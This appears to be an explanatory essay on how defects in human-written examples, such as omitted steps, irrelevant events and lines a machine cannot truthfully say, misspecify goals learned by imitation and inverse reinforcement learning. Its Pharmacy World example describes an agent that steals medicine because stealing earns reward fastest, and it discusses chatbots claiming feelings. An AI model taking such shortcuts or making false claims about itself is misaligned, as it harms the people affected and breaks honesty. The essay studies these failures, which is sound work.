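# Noise, Omissions and Errors in Human-Written Examples as a Source of Misspecified Goals

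## How human-written examples come to define a machine's goal

Machine-learning systems often learn what to do from examples that people supply. For instance, an engineer may write sample answers for a chatbot to copy, or a driver may steer a car while a computer records the steering. An exemplar is any story, description, answer or recorded performance that a learner receives as an example of what somebody wants. An exemplar that shows a person doing the task, action by action, is also called a demonstration.

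Developers use human-written examples largely because it is hard to specify a goal directly with a reward function, a rule that gives a learning agent a number for each action or outcome, which the agent learns to maximise. *Towards Learning From Stories* (Harrison and Riedl, 2016) describes how this can fail in Pharmacy World, a small simulated town where an agent has to bring medicine home. An agent rewarded only for getting the strong drugs tends to steal them, because stealing takes the fewest actions. This is goal misspecification, a gap between what people want and what the learner is rewarded for or trained to reproduce. Ordinary stories about buying medicine seem to contain the knowledge that the rule lacked, and *Using Stories to Teach Human Values to Artificial Agents* (Riedl and Harrison, 2016) hypothesises that a machine able to understand stories could learn the values that a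 culture holds tacitly. But people write stories for other people, and using them as examples for a machine can also misspecify the goal.

### Three routes from exemplar to goal

The most direct use of exemplars is to copy them. In imitation learning a system learns to reproduce the actions or words that the exemplars contain; for language models the usual name is supervised fine-tuning. *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* (2026) gives the standard form. Collect pairs of a prompt x and a response y, and adjust the model to make this loss as small as possible:

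L = −Σ log p(y | x)

Here p(y | x) is the probability that the model gives to y, the response in the collection. The formula does not take into account whether y was a good response. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, make the same observation about imitation in general, which needs only pairs of situations and actions and does not assume that the actions were the best ones. *Ask, Clarify, Optimize* (2026), a paper on inventory control, describes using this property to simulate a manager of limited rationality, flaws included, by fine-tuning a language model on human responses.

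People no longer write all of this material. *Deep Research* (2025), a survey of AI systems that carry out research tasks, describes two common substitutes for costly expert examples: output from a stronger model and output from the model itself. If the stronger model was trained on human-written examples, it may pass on their defects.

Inverse reinforcement learning uses the same examples to infer a reward function that would explain them. Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, posed the problem for optimal behaviour. Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning by Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, treated the expert as someone trying to maximise a reward. A reward function can guide an agent in situations that no example covers. The largest published application that Rawat and Rust know of used 110 million Google Maps trips to infer travellers' route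 preferences, and improved the quality of the recommended routes by 16 to 24 per cent. However, many different reward functions can explain the same behaviour, so the method needs a further assumption about how people choose. A common assumption is that people pick better options more often but not always, with a probability that rises exponentially with the option's value.

A reward function can also come directly from the events in a text. *Learning From Stories* (Harrison and Riedl, 2016) describes Quixote, a system that collects stories about one situation, extracts the events, and rewards an agent for actions that move it through a story. This requires action correspondence, which means matching events in a story to actions available in the agent's environment. The stories define a space of acceptable behaviour, and the agent finds an efficient path within it, whereas inverse reinforcement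 learning would look for a reward that reproduces every story.

Learning to copy examples overlaps with inferring a goal from them. In *Beyond Imitation*, Li, Vu and colleagues (2025) proved that the objective of supervised fine-tuning is a special case of one form of inverse reinforcement learning, so a model that learns to copy text also acquires an implicit reward for each word or word fragment. *From Demonstrations to Rewards* (2025) fits an explicit reward model to the demonstrations and uses it to train the language model further.

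### How a flaw becomes part of the target

On all three routes, a defect in the examples can change the target of learning, and a more capable learner then fits the wrong target more closely. This is worse than a defect that only slows learning, which more data or computing time would fix.

Suppose that 100 people describe fetching a medicine and 30 of them leave out paying for it. A model that learns by imitation reaches its lowest loss when it also leaves out payment 30 per cent of the time. Its loss on that one choice, summed over the 100 stories, is about 61. A model that left out payment only 5 per cent of the time would behave better but have a loss of about 93, and training would push it towards 30 per cent.

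Under the exponential assumption above, inverse reinforcement learning turns the same 70–30 split into a difference in value of about 0.85, the natural logarithm of 70/30. Each unit of value multiplies the odds of a choice by about 2.7. The learner therefore infers a mild preference for paying, which a long queue might outweigh, although the people who wrote the stories regard payment as an obligation.

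When the reward is built from a story's events, the agent gets no reward for paying if the story never mentions payment. If every other action carries a small penalty, as in Harrison and Riedl's design, the agent loses less reward by leaving without paying. Harrison and Riedl point out that an agent can fill some gaps in a story by trial and error, for instance by travelling to a shop that the story's character simply enters. But trial and error adds only the missing steps that the environment requires. An agent has to reach a shop before entering it, but nothing forces it to pay before leaving, and in Pharmacy World it can steal.

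### Five defects in one story

Harrison and Riedl compiled an early list of problems in the stories people write to train agents. In a February 2016 workshop paper, they noted that writers skip events, describe the same event in different words, make errors, and include events that make no sense in the scenario. In their conference paper *Learning From Stories*, later that year, they added that writers include actions that do not exist in the agent's world. They used the list to justify cleaning the stories before training, but did not report how often each problem occurred.

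An invented story about collecting a prescription contains all five:

> Maya walked to the pharmacy. On the way she stopped to stroke a dog. At the chemist's she waited in line. The pharmacist handed her the tablets, and she gave him her prescription. She could tell by the smell that they were the right ones. Then she went home.

Any adult can tell what happened in the story. Suppose instead that the learner is a delivery robot that can travel, wait, take things, hand things over and pay by card. Suppose it also reads literally, assuming that every event in the story belongs to the task, that no other event does, and that different words mean different things.

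The example uses both "pharmacy" and "chemist's" for one shop, so a learner that takes the words literally would conclude that the errand involves two shops. Inconsistent wording across many authors causes a less obvious error. If 40 people in 100 write "pharmacy", 35 write "chemist's" and 25 write "drugstore", all of them mention the shop, but no name appears in half of the stories. A literal learner that keeps only the steps found in most stories would drop the visit.

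Maya never pays. This is an omission, a step in the task that the author left out. The robot would conclude that fetching medicine does not involve payment.

The dog is irrelevant to the errand. A robot that copies the story will look for a dog to stroke, and a robot with an event-based reward will receive some reward for finding one. Inverse reinforcement learning produces the oddest result, because Maya spends extra time on the detour and so appears to want it. She may in fact like dogs, but the method would wrongly treat stroking one as part of the errand's purpose.

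In the example, the pharmacist hands over the tablets before he sees the prescription. Both events are correct, but the example puts them in the wrong order. A literal learner would conclude that one takes the medicine first and shows the prescription afterwards. A pharmacist who insists on the proper order would stop a robot that had learned this, but nothing would stop it from taking medicine from an unattended shelf.

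The robot has no sense of smell, so the check on the tablets is impossible content, something the learner has no means to carry out or know. A language model can copy the sentence anyway and claim to have smelled the tablets. For an agent that acts, the designer can match "smell" to some action the robot does have, and so reward the wrong thing, or delete the event. Deleting it also removes its purpose, which was to make sure that the tablets were the right ones, and leaves the robot with no reason to check them by any other means. An agent may also need actions that no story mentions, as Harrison, Banerjee and Riedl note in *Learning from Stories: Using Natural Communication to Train Believable Agents*. For example, a robot may have to recharge its battery, which Maya does not have to do.

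### Random and systematic error

The harm a defect does depends heavily on whether the authors share it. Random errors occur independently in each author's work. If each of 100 authors has a one-in-five chance of forgetting to mention payment, about 80 stories still include it, and the chance that more than half leave it out is below one in a billion. Systematic errors are common to the authors. If nine in ten leave payment out for the same reason, it appears in about ten of 100 stories or 1,000 of 10,000, so collecting more stories only gives a more precise estimate of how seldom people mention paying.

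Random errors cancel only if the method pools the examples in some way, as majority rule does. A language model that draws its answers in proportion to the probabilities it has learned does not pool them, and would leave out payment in about a fifth of its answers. When many people err independently, the majority can do better than any one of them. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical account of training language models, claims that a model trained to imitate can at best become as good as the demonstrator, which is true of a single demonstrator but not always of a group. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) credits Syed and Schapire with a related result from 2007, a method of learning from a human's behaviour that may outperform the human.

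Of the five defects, ordering mistakes and stray dogs tend to differ between authors. Impossible content is more often systematic, because none of the authors knows what the robot can do. Omission is systematic when all the authors find the same step too obvious to mention.

Methods for inferring preferences have usually treated departures from the best choice as "random noise". In *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2015) objected that human departures are more systematic, giving the example of someone who smokes every day while wishing to quit. A learner that assumes random noise sees the same choice daily and infers that the person likes smoking. It can correctly predict that the person will smoke tomorrow and still be wrong about what they value. In one of the paper's simulations, an agent ate at a doughnut shop twice and at a vegetarian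 café once. A model that allowed for temptation put the probability that the agent preferred the café at 0.59, while a model that did not inferred a preference for doughnuts. The first model's estimate is only slightly above even odds, and three meals could not support much more confidence.

Real mistakes are often neither completely random nor completely consistent. *Uncertain Decisions Facilitate Better Preference Learning* (2021) gives the example of an emergency-room doctor who doesn't send heart-attack patients home at random, or send all of them home, but is more likely to overlook certain data or give some evidence too much weight. To infer the doctor's goal despite such habits, a learner needs a fairly accurate model of them. *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (2022) proves that even a tiny error in the model can produce a large error in the inferred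 reward, although in its experiments more accurate models consistently gave smaller errors.

### Why people leave out what a machine needs

Maya's author had a good reason not to mention payment. In *Logic and Conversation*, Grice (1975) described conversation as a cooperative activity governed by maxims. Under his maxim of quantity, as set out in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paul Grice*, speakers should be as informative as required, and no more. In one of Grice's examples, a driver says he is low on gas, and someone replies that there is a station around the corner. The speaker doesn't add that the station is open or that it sells fuel. Both people know what stations are for, and spelling it out would waste the driver's time or make him wonder what was wrong with the place.

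An author who wrote that Maya paid, took her receipt and put her card back in her wallet would break the second half of the maxim in the same way. Between people, the omission is good communication because the reader fills in the missing step from shared knowledge. The robot lacks that knowledge, so the text gives it less information than it needs.

Leaving a step out can also imply that it did not happen. In eCampusOntario's *Chapter 8*, a textbook chapter on pragmatics, Aya asks whether Raj fed the cat and cleaned the litterbox. Bo answers that Raj fed the cat, and Aya infers that Raj did not clean the litterbox. People use context to decide whether an unmentioned step obviously happened or did not happen at all, but a literal learner always assumes that it did not happen.

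Unlike the robot, a modern language model has been trained on many accounts of people paying in shops, which may help it interpret a story. But fine-tuning still trains it to reproduce the example answer, even if that answer omits payment.

A designer might instead build a learner that assumes its teacher is being helpful and reads meaning into what the teacher leaves out. *Literal or Pedagogic Human?* (Milli and Dragan, 2019) examines this idea with a robot that knows it may walk on pavement but not whether it may walk on grass. When both are allowed, a person who is just walking somewhere is equally likely to use either, while a person who is teaching would step on the grass to show that it is allowed. If the person walks on the pavement, a robot that starts from even odds and assumes ordinary walking should put the probability that grass is forbidden at two thirds. A robot that assumes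 teaching becomes certain that grass is forbidden, and may be wrong. Milli and Dragan proved that when the person and robot share a goal, wrongly assuming that the person is teaching never does better than wrongly assuming that they are not. They also tested the robots on demonstrations from an earlier experiment with 60 people. The robot that assumed teaching did slightly worse even with people who were trying to teach, though the difference was not statistically significant. Milli and Dragan's explanation, which has some support in the data, is that people vary in how much they teach, so any single assumption is wrong for many of them.

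## How often people's examples are inconsistent, incomplete or wrong

Harrison and Riedl listed the defects in crowdsourced stories without counting them. Other researchers have counted defects in stories, step-by-step descriptions, chat transcripts and programming tasks. They used different judges and different definitions of a defect, so their percentages are hard to compare.

### Sentences that fit no common event

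For his doctoral thesis, *Learning Knowledge to Support Domain-Independent Narrative Intelligence*, which Riedl supervised, Li (2015) collected stories about nine situations so that a computer could learn how each one usually unfolds. Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online market for small tasks, wrote the stories for $0.60 to $1 each. Li asked them to cover the situation from beginning to end, put one activity in each sentence and avoid complicated grammar. He rejected stories that broke too many of these rules and corrected small errors such as misspellings by hand, so his counts describe stories he had already screened.

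Li himself grouped the sentences that described the same event so that he could test his software against these groups. He called a sentence noisy if it belonged to no group.

| Situation | Stories | Common events | Noisy sentences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast-food restaurant | 30 | 21 | 2.7% |
| Pumping gas | 59 | 41 | 6.7% |
| Buying medicine at a pharmacy | 69 | 58 | 17.0% |
| Date at a movie theatre | 78 | 56 | 20.9% |
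| Bank robbery | 60 | 44 | 22.6% |
| Boarding an airplane | 61 | 49 | 27.3% |
| Discovering a husband's affair | 79 | 59 | 40.2% |
| Making coffee | 36 | 35 | 42.1% |
| Wedding proposal | 37 | 26 | 49.7% |

Across all nine collections, about 1,700 of roughly 6,500 sentences were noisy, or 26 per cent.

According to Li, the noise consists of events peculiar to one author's story and sentences that describe the surroundings, so a noisy sentence need not be a mistake. In one of his bank-robbery stories, the robber thanks the teller after she hands him the money. That is plausible, but if hardly anyone else mentions it, the sentence counts as noise. The rule also misses some real defects. If many authors put the same two events in the wrong order, their sentences still fall into common groups and count as clean. A step that nobody mentions leaves no sentence to count. The percentages therefore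 mostly measure unusual or irrelevant content, like the dog in Maya's story.

The wide range probably reflects how much freedom each situation allows. Customers at a fast-food restaurant go through much the same steps every time, while people propose marriage in all sorts of ways. The number of stories also matters. If three in 100 authors had the ring hidden in a dessert, that event would turn up about once in 37 stories and count as noise, but it would turn up about 11 times in 370 stories and could form its own group. Wedding proposals and coffee making, the two noisiest situations, were among the three with the fewest stories. However, the fast-food collection was the smallest and had the least noise, so size cannot be the whole explanation.

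Wanzare, Zarcone and colleagues at Saarland University found less of this kind of noise when they asked for plain lists of steps. For *DeScript*, they hired 320 native English speakers to describe 40 everyday activities in 5 to 16 short steps. Four trained computational linguistics students then examined 50 descriptions of each of ten activities and grouped the steps that served the same purpose. They excluded 446 of 4,230 steps, or 10.5 per cent, because a step occurred only once or did not belong to the activity. One participant's instructions for riding a bus included praying that it would be on time. The excluded share ranged from about 6 per cent for baking a cake to 19 per cent for grocery shopping.

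The difference from Li's 26 per cent may come from what people were asked to write. A story needs characters and a setting, which invite more incidental detail than a list of steps does. But the two projects also covered different activities and used different judges, so comparing them does not isolate the effect of asking for a story.

### Misunderstandings and differences in wording

Some descriptions are entirely unusable. Regneri, Koller and Pinkal, in *Learning Script Knowledge with Web Experiments* (2010), asked 25 people to describe each of 22 scenarios and received 493 descriptions. They discarded 15 per cent, either because the English was too poor or because the writer had not followed the instructions, for instance by misunderstanding the scenario or listing the steps out of order. Wanzare and colleagues, who accepted only native speakers, removed 7 per cent of theirs for unclear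 language or misunderstanding. Regneri and colleagues had no such restriction, which may account for part of the difference.

Both figures might have been higher if the writers had been less free to choose their subjects. Regneri and colleagues let people skip a scenario if they gave a reason, and people did so 57 times, most often because they did not know how the activity worked. Creating a home page had the highest share of refusals, and nobody refused to explain how to make scrambled eggs. People required to answer every question would presumably guess at some of them.

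Differences in wording were far more common than misunderstandings. In the descriptions that Regneri and colleagues collected, 93 per cent of the step descriptions occurred only once. People rarely used the same phrase even when they meant the same step. The fast-food descriptions, for example, include "order at counter", "place an order" and "tell cashier your order". These differences don't matter to a human reader, but a learner that took the wording literally would find almost nothing that the writers agreed on.

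### Steps that authors leave out

Omissions are harder to count than stray sentences because a judge has to decide what should have been there. One way to avoid this judgment is to compare what different people wrote. In the fast-food scenario, Regneri and colleagues found that some writers did not mention eating the food.

One of their examples suggests a cause other than obviousness. The description starts at the restaurant door, breaks the payment into several steps, including swiping the card and taking the receipt, and stops after the customer collects a drink. It has 16 steps, the most that the form allowed, so the author may have run out of room. Two shorter descriptions cover payment in a single step and do reach the meal. The level of detail that an author chooses can therefore affect which parts of the task are left out.

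Wanzare and colleagues had workers compare pairs of descriptions of the same activity, written by different people. Workers could link each step highlighted in one description to a matching step in the other, mark where it would have come if the other author had mentioned it, or say that no link was possible. Of 31,125 links, 59 per cent went to a matching step and 31 per cent (9,508) marked a place where the other author had left the step out. These omissions made up 39 per cent of the links for flying in an airplane and 24 per cent for riding a bus.

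These results don't show that authors leave out three steps in ten, because the researchers deliberately chose many steps that their software had trouble grouping, and these are likely to include unusual ones. Some of the missing steps were also optional, such as setting a timer when baking a cake. Judges did not always agree on whether a step was missing. When one author wrote "take the book home" and another wrote only "leave library", the workers marked a gap, while the experts thought leaving the library covered it.

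Writers also disagree about where an activity begins and ends. *Crowdsourcing Narrative Intelligence* (Li, Lee-Urban and colleagues, 2012) found this in 68 stories about a date at a movie theatre. Some stories begin before the couple reach the theatre and others begin later, and some follow the couple home. The early and late events therefore appear in fewer stories, so a learner has less evidence about them.

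Li and colleagues asked workers to check what their program had learned about the order of 59 pairs of events. Where the program had found no fixed order, the workers agreed with it only 28 per cent of the time. To see how much thin evidence at the start and end of the story mattered, the researchers then removed the pairs that involved events before buying the tickets or three events at the end of the evening. Agreement on the pairs without a fixed order rose to 33 per cent, and it rose more for pairs on which the workers agreed among themselves. But agreement over all pairs fell from 53 to 49 per cent, so thin evidence explains only part of the program's errors.

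People who write for ordinary readers leave out much more than people who know they are supposed to describe an activity step by step. Gordon and Van Durme, in *Reporting Bias and Knowledge Acquisition* (2013), use the term reporting bias for the difference between how often something happens and how often people write about it. They counted phrases in about a trillion words of web text from around 2006. "Murdered" appeared 2.8 million times and "breathed" only 0.7 million times. "Was late" was 15 times as common as "was on time".

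Few of these comparisons can be checked against reliable real-world frequencies, but the one for accidents can. In 2006 the United States had about 101,000 motorcycle crashes and 83 plane crashes, counting any event that damaged a plane. Yet web text mentioned plane crashes more than twice as often as motorcycle crashes. A learner that estimated frequency from the number of mentions would wrongly rank plane crashes as more common.

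Gordon and Van Durme suggest that people are less likely to state something the more they expect it, in line with Grice's maxim of quantity. People rarely write "I paid for the book and then I owned it", for example. However, they do report unsurprising facts that they care about and leave out unusual facts that are trivial, so the bias is difficult to correct with a single adjustment, such as assuming that everything rare in text is common in life. The bias also differs between kinds of writing, since sports pages and celebrity magazines leave out different things. Gordon and Van Durme do not claim to have measured its overall size, which would require real-world frequencies for many kinds of event.

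The bias is systematic, so adding more text of the same kind does not remove it. Gordon and Van Durme retell a story about Cyc, a long-running project to give a computer common sense. The system once inferred that everyone born before 1900 was famous, because all the people from that time in its knowledge base were.

A text can still imply knowledge that its writer left out. The sentence "I forgot the money to buy groceries" makes sense only if people use money to buy things. Gordon and Van Durme recommend that learning systems look for such unstated assumptions, and for remarks about failed expectations, such as "I dropped the glass, but it didn't break". The web contains a great many sentences like these, but a collection of 70 stories about one errand may contain none.

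### Lines that a machine cannot truthfully say

A statement that is true when a person writes it can be false when a machine repeats it. In *Robots-Dont-Cry*, Gros, Li and Yu (2022) measured how often this happens in material used to train chatbots. They took about 100 short exchanges from each of nine sources, seven written by people and two containing replies from existing chatbots. They showed each exchange to workers in the United States as a conversation with a machine, and asked whether the machine could truthfully give that reply. Some workers imagined a futuristic humanoid robot and others an advanced chatbot on a phone or smart speaker, but this made only a marginal difference to the ratings.

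The workers answered on a scale from 1 to 5. A reply counted as possible if both its average and median ratings were at least 3, so borderline replies counted. The researchers also filtered out careless respondents, for example by repeating a question and checking whether the answers matched. Fewer than half of the surveys passed all the checks, which left an average of about four ratings per question.

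The share of impossible replies depended heavily on what the human authors were doing. It was close to zero in MultiWOZ, a collection of conversations about tasks such as restaurant bookings, where a person playing the assistant wrote the replies. It was about 10 per cent where the author was comforting someone or asking for a charity donation, 14 per cent where the author was discussing a Wikipedia article, and 20 per cent in Reddit posts. It reached about 30 per cent in Multi-Session Chat, where paid workers got to know each other while playing assigned characters.

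The character descriptions, which chatbot designers use to give a system a consistent personality, did worst. The workers judged about half of the sentences in them impossible for a machine. Each description has three to five sentences. If the impossible ones were scattered at random, a four-sentence description would have about a one-in-16 chance of containing none.

These percentages measure workers' opinions about imaginary machines. Gros and colleagues read 215 explanations for replies that had received at least one rating of 3 or lower, and could make no clear sense of 80 of them. The most common intelligible reason, given in 25 cases, was that machines have no feelings or preferences. The count would probably change with different raters, and these raters were more educated than Americans in general and mostly under 50.

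Even so, the difference between booking a restaurant and chatting is too large for a few odd ratings to explain. It suggests that impossible content depends less on how careful writers are than on the role they have in mind. People writing as themselves often mention their daughters or their favourite pizza, which people writing as an assistant rarely do. Asking writers to proofread would not help, because these statements are correct for the person writing them.

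### Faulty tasks and tests in programming

The most thorough recent audits are of tasks that developers use to test AI systems. SWE-bench is a collection of problems from real software projects. A model receives a person's written report of a problem and the program's code at the time, and has to produce a fix. Automatic tests, which the model never sees, then check whether the problem is gone and whether everything else still works.

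If the report omits a detail, it may allow several sensible fixes when the tests accept only one. A model can then follow the report and still fail. OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified*, published in February 2026, describes an earlier attempt to remove problems of this kind. In 2024, experienced software engineers reviewed 1,699 problems, with three checking each one, and OpenAI selected 500 of them to form SWE-bench Verified.

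OpenAI later reviewed 138 of those 500 problems again, this time with at least six engineers on each. It reports that at least 59.4 per cent of the 138, or about 82 problems, had faulty tests that rejected correct solutions, although all of them had passed the earlier review.

The company chose the 138 problems because its o3 model had not solved them reliably in 64 attempts. A test that rejects correct answers is one reason a model might keep failing, so the rate of faulty tests is probably much lower among the other 362 problems. Even if none of those had faulty tests, the share in the whole set would be about 16 per cent.

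OpenAI recommended that developers report results on SWE-bench Pro instead, but in July 2026 it judged about 30 per cent of that benchmark's 731 tasks to be broken too.

Both benchmarks are test sets, where a faulty test only makes a model look worse than it is. If a developer used the same faulty tests to reward a model in training, they would withhold reward from correct solutions and give it for guessing details that nobody had asked for. The audits do not establish how common such faults are in training tasks, but they show that three expert reviewers per problem can miss many faults, so a single quick check of training material is hard to rely on.

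### Why a count does not give the effect

The same defect rate can affect different learners very differently. In Li's collection of wedding proposals, 239 of 481 sentences were noisy. A language model trained to copy those stories would learn to produce unusual sentences about half the time, which a storyteller might want. A program that kept only the common events would discard all 239, if it could recognise them. Li's own program sorted the wedding and coffee stories less accurately than those in most of the other collections, but the wedding and coffee collections were small as well as noisy, so he could not tell how much the noise contributed.

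Conversely, a defect can change the goal even if it barely shows up in a count of errors. If 70 authors all left payment out of their stories about fetching medicine, an audit of their sentences might find no errors.

The chatbot study comes closest to connecting the rate in the examples with a trained system's behaviour. One of its two sources of machine-written replies was Blender, a chatbot trained on a mixture much like the Reddit posts, character-based chats, Wikipedia discussions and comforting conversations described above. Gros and colleagues found that about a third of Blender's replies were impossible for a machine. This rate is at least as high as in any of those four kinds of conversation, where it ranged from about 10 to 30 per cent.

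Training may have amplified the defect, or Blender's human partners may have asked more personal questions than the people in the training conversations did. With about 100 replies from each source, a difference of a few percentage points could also be due to chance. Telling these explanations apart would require training the same system twice, with and without the impossible lines, and asking both versions the same questions.

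## What can and cannot be inferred from flawed examples

With enough examples, a learner can correct for mistakes that authors make independently of one another. More examples do not help it work out how often people do something from how often they mention it, or separate what people want from the mistakes they make. Both tasks require information from outside the examples.

### What random mistakes cost

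Angluin and Laird (1988), in *Learning From Noisy Examples*, studied how a learner can find a yes-or-no rule when some examples are mislabelled. They describe a customs official learning to recognise smugglers on sight. During training, the official searches every traveller and notes who was carrying contraband. Occasionally a search misses something, or turns up goods that a smuggler hid in an innocent traveller's bag. They assume that the mistakes are independent and that each label has the same probability e, below one half, of being wrong.

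Even the correct rule then disagrees with a share e of the labels, on average. A rule that misjudges a share d of travellers disagrees with more of them:

disagreement = e + d(1 − 2e)

If 20 per cent of the labels are wrong, the correct rule disagrees with 20 per cent of them, and a rule that misjudges one traveller in five disagrees with 32 per cent. If 40 per cent are wrong, the figures are 40 and 44 per cent. The official can still find a good rule by choosing the one with the fewest disagreements, but needs many more travellers to tell 44 per cent from 40 than to tell 32 from 20.

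The sample this method needs grows with the inverse square of the gap, or by a factor of 1/(1 − 2e)². The factor is 2.8 when 20 per cent of the labels are wrong and 25 when 40 per cent are. At 50 per cent the labels contain no information. Suppose the official has 1,000 candidate rules and wants to be 98 per cent sure of choosing one that misjudges at most one traveller in five. Angluin and Laird's reasoning gives a sufficient sample of about 580 travellers with no wrong labels, 1,600 with 20 per cent wrong and 14,400 with 40 per cent wrong. These are upper bounds, so a smaller sample might work. If the official knew that every label was correct, about 55 travellers would be enough, because the official could reject any rule that made a mistake. With that approach, though, a single wrong label could eliminate the correct rule.

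The official does not have to know the error rate in advance, because Angluin and Laird show how to estimate it from the sample if it is below one half. Finding the rule that disagrees with the fewest examples can take an impractical amount of computing, but they give a fast method for one important class of logical formulas.

The result depends heavily on the mistakes being independent. Angluin and Laird contrast it with a model in which an adversary chooses the mistakes. For many kinds of rule, no method can succeed in that model once the share of bad examples reaches the share of misjudgments the learner will accept. An official who accepts one misjudgment in five could cope with random mistakes in 40 per cent of the examples, but not with malicious mistakes in 20 per cent of them.

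People who write stories for a machine rarely want to mislead it, but their shared habits also break the assumption that errors are independent. If most authors leave out payment, the rule about payment that conflicts with the fewest stories is wrong, even if the collection contains few mistakes overall.

### Copied mistakes and their consequences

The official can ignore labels that conflict with the best rule, but a system that chooses each action as often as it appears in the examples will reproduce the mistakes. If demonstrators make a mistake in 2 per cent of steps and the system learns this rate exactly, its chance of completing 50 steps without a mistake is 0.98 to the power of 50, or 36 per cent. More demonstrations would bring its error rate closer to 2 per cent rather than zero.

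One mistake can also cause others. An agent's actions determine what it faces next, so a wrong turn may take it somewhere that no demonstrator went. Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, showed that the resulting loss can grow with the square of the length of the task. Suppose that, in the situations the expert visits, the learner departs from the expert's choice with an average probability of at most ε per step. Suppose also that the cost of each step lies between 0 and 1. Over T steps, the learner's expected cost exceeds the expert's by at most

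T²ε

The learner has up to T chances to make its first mistake, each with a probability of about ε. In the worst case, that mistake spoils up to T remaining steps, so the bound on the expected loss is about T²ε. With an error rate of one in 1,000 and 50 steps, the bound is 2.5. If each mistake affected only the step on which it happened, the expected loss would be 0.05.

At an error rate of 2 per cent, the bound for 50 steps is 50, the same as assuming that every step goes wrong. A direct calculation shows that the learner loses about 19 of the 50 steps on average if it never recovers from its first mistake, and one if it recovers from each mistake at once. Real tasks lie between these extremes. A driver can usually correct a slight drift, but a robot cannot undo dropping a glass bottle.

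Errors can compound even when the examples are flawless. A perfect driver never drifts towards the verge and so never shows how to get back from it. A demonstration that includes a mistake and a recovery can therefore teach something that a flawless one leaves out. If the demonstrators make mistakes that worsen their performance, the learner's own shortfall is added to theirs, because the bound compares the learner with the demonstrator and not with ideal behaviour.

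Ross and Bagnell proposed two methods that train the learner over several rounds of interaction. The learner moves gradually from the expert's behaviour to its own, so it encounters some of the consequences of its mistakes during training. Both methods have better guarantees than plain copying. Ross and Bagnell tested them on a racing game, using a human player's actions, and on Mario Bros., using the actions of a near-optimal planning program.

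### Why more text does not reveal an unmentioned step

Omissions raise a different problem. Let p be the share of occasions on which people perform a step, and let q be the share of those occasions on which the author mentions it. If authors never invent the step, the share of texts that mention it is

p × q

Suppose that one text in five mentions payment. This could happen if every customer pays and a fifth of the authors mention it, if only a fifth of customers pay and the authors always mention it, or if half of customers pay and the authors mention it two times in five. A learner given only this share cannot determine which case is true.

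A larger collection only makes the estimate of the product more precise. The margin of error is about 8 percentage points with 100 texts and about 0.8 with 10,000, but in both cases p could be anywhere from about 0.2 to 1. The texts do establish that minimum, because at least a fifth of the customers must have paid.

Outside knowledge can narrow the range of possible values for p. A shop's till records would show p directly. If a researcher knew that authors mention routine steps between 20 and 40 per cent of the time, p would have to be between 0.5 and 1.

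Two accounts of the same visit would also help a learner separate p, the share of visits that include payment, from q, the chance that an author mentions a payment that happened. A single author mentions payment in a share p × q of visits, and both authors mention it in a share p × q², so dividing the second share by the first gives q. If everyone pays and authors mention it a fifth of the time, both accounts will include payment for 4 per cent of visits. If a fifth of people pay and authors always mention it, the figure is 20 per cent. The method assumes that the two authors omit payment independently. If unusual features of a visit made both more likely to mention payment, the learner would overestimate q and underestimate p. The method also doesn't work for invented stories, because each author describes a different event.

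Writers often mention some outcomes more readily than others, which makes the texts still more misleading. In the web text described earlier, "was late" was 15 times as common as "was on time". A learner that took these counts as frequencies would conclude that people are late 94 per cent of the time. If people are really late one time in ten, writers must be 135 times as likely to mention a late arrival as a punctual one. The learner cannot tell from the counts alone how often people are really late.

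### Assumptions about the author

A learner can make up for some of the missing information by assuming something about how authors choose what to include. Suppose a robot starts with even odds on whether payment belongs to an errand, and then reads one story that does not mention it. If authors mention payment with probability q when it does belong, the robot should put the probability that it does not belong at

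1 / (2 − q)

With q at 0.2, the probability that payment is not part of the errand is 56 per cent, so one story without payment hardly changes the robot's estimate. With q at 1, the probability is 100 per cent. The grass example from Milli and Dragan has the same structure, with q at 0.5 for someone who is just walking somewhere and at 1 for someone who is teaching.

Milli and Dragan prove in three steps that expecting teaching is the riskier assumption. A robot that expects teaching is, by definition, the best partner for a person who teaches, so replacing it with a robot that expects ordinary behaviour cannot improve the result. If the person then stops teaching, the result still cannot improve, because Milli and Dragan assume that teaching works at least as well with that robot as ordinary behaviour does. The robot that expects ordinary behaviour is the best partner for a person who is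 not teaching, so bringing back the robot that expects teaching cannot help. The worst of the four pairings is therefore a person who is not teaching and a robot that expects teaching.

In one experiment, people played in a small grid with a goal worth 10 points and tiles in three colours. Tiles of each colour were either safe or deducted 2 points, which gave eight possible reward functions. Participants earned two cents a point. In one condition, they played only for their own score. In the other, they also earned the points that a learner would score after watching them, and they were more likely to visit several safe colours and to loop over safe tiles repeatedly.

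The model of teaching predicted these people's actions fairly well, but it did not help the robot infer the reward. Milli and Dragan then let the robot estimate how much each person was teaching, and this made no difference. They conclude that a model can predict people's actions better without improving the robot's inference about their goals. So a researcher cannot rely on predictive accuracy alone to choose a model of the person who gave the examples.

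### Demonstrators who know something the learner does not

A demonstration can show every action and still leave out the reasons. Suppose a courier collects medicine and pays at the counter only when an order is not prepaid. Half of her orders are prepaid, and she learns which ones from a message on her phone, but the recording does not include her phone.

A learner that copies her actions from the recording pays half of the time, at random. On about a quarter of its errands, nobody pays for the medicine, and on another quarter, the medicine is paid for twice. More recordings would not help, because none of them includes the message.

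The learner can also mistake its own actions for evidence about the task. In the recordings, the courier walked past the till only when the order was prepaid. Many language models and similar systems predict each event from everything before it, including their own earlier actions. Such a system may walk past the till at random, then treat this as evidence that the order is prepaid, and might even tell the pharmacist so. *Shaking the foundations* (2021) calls this kind of mistake a delusion.

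To avoid it, the learner has to treat its own action as an intervention, something it caused rather than observed. Walking past the till would then leave the probability that the order is prepaid at one half until the pharmacist's reply provided evidence. This requires a model of what causes what. *Shaking the foundations* shows that a system can learn to distinguish its actions from its observations if it gets suitable teaching signals. For its actions, it needs counterfactual signals, such as what the expert would have done in its place, which an ordinary collection of finished demonstrations does not contain. The problem does not arise if the demonstrator has no hidden information, and the paper notes that it may not matter much in many domains.

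### Strong preference or careful choice

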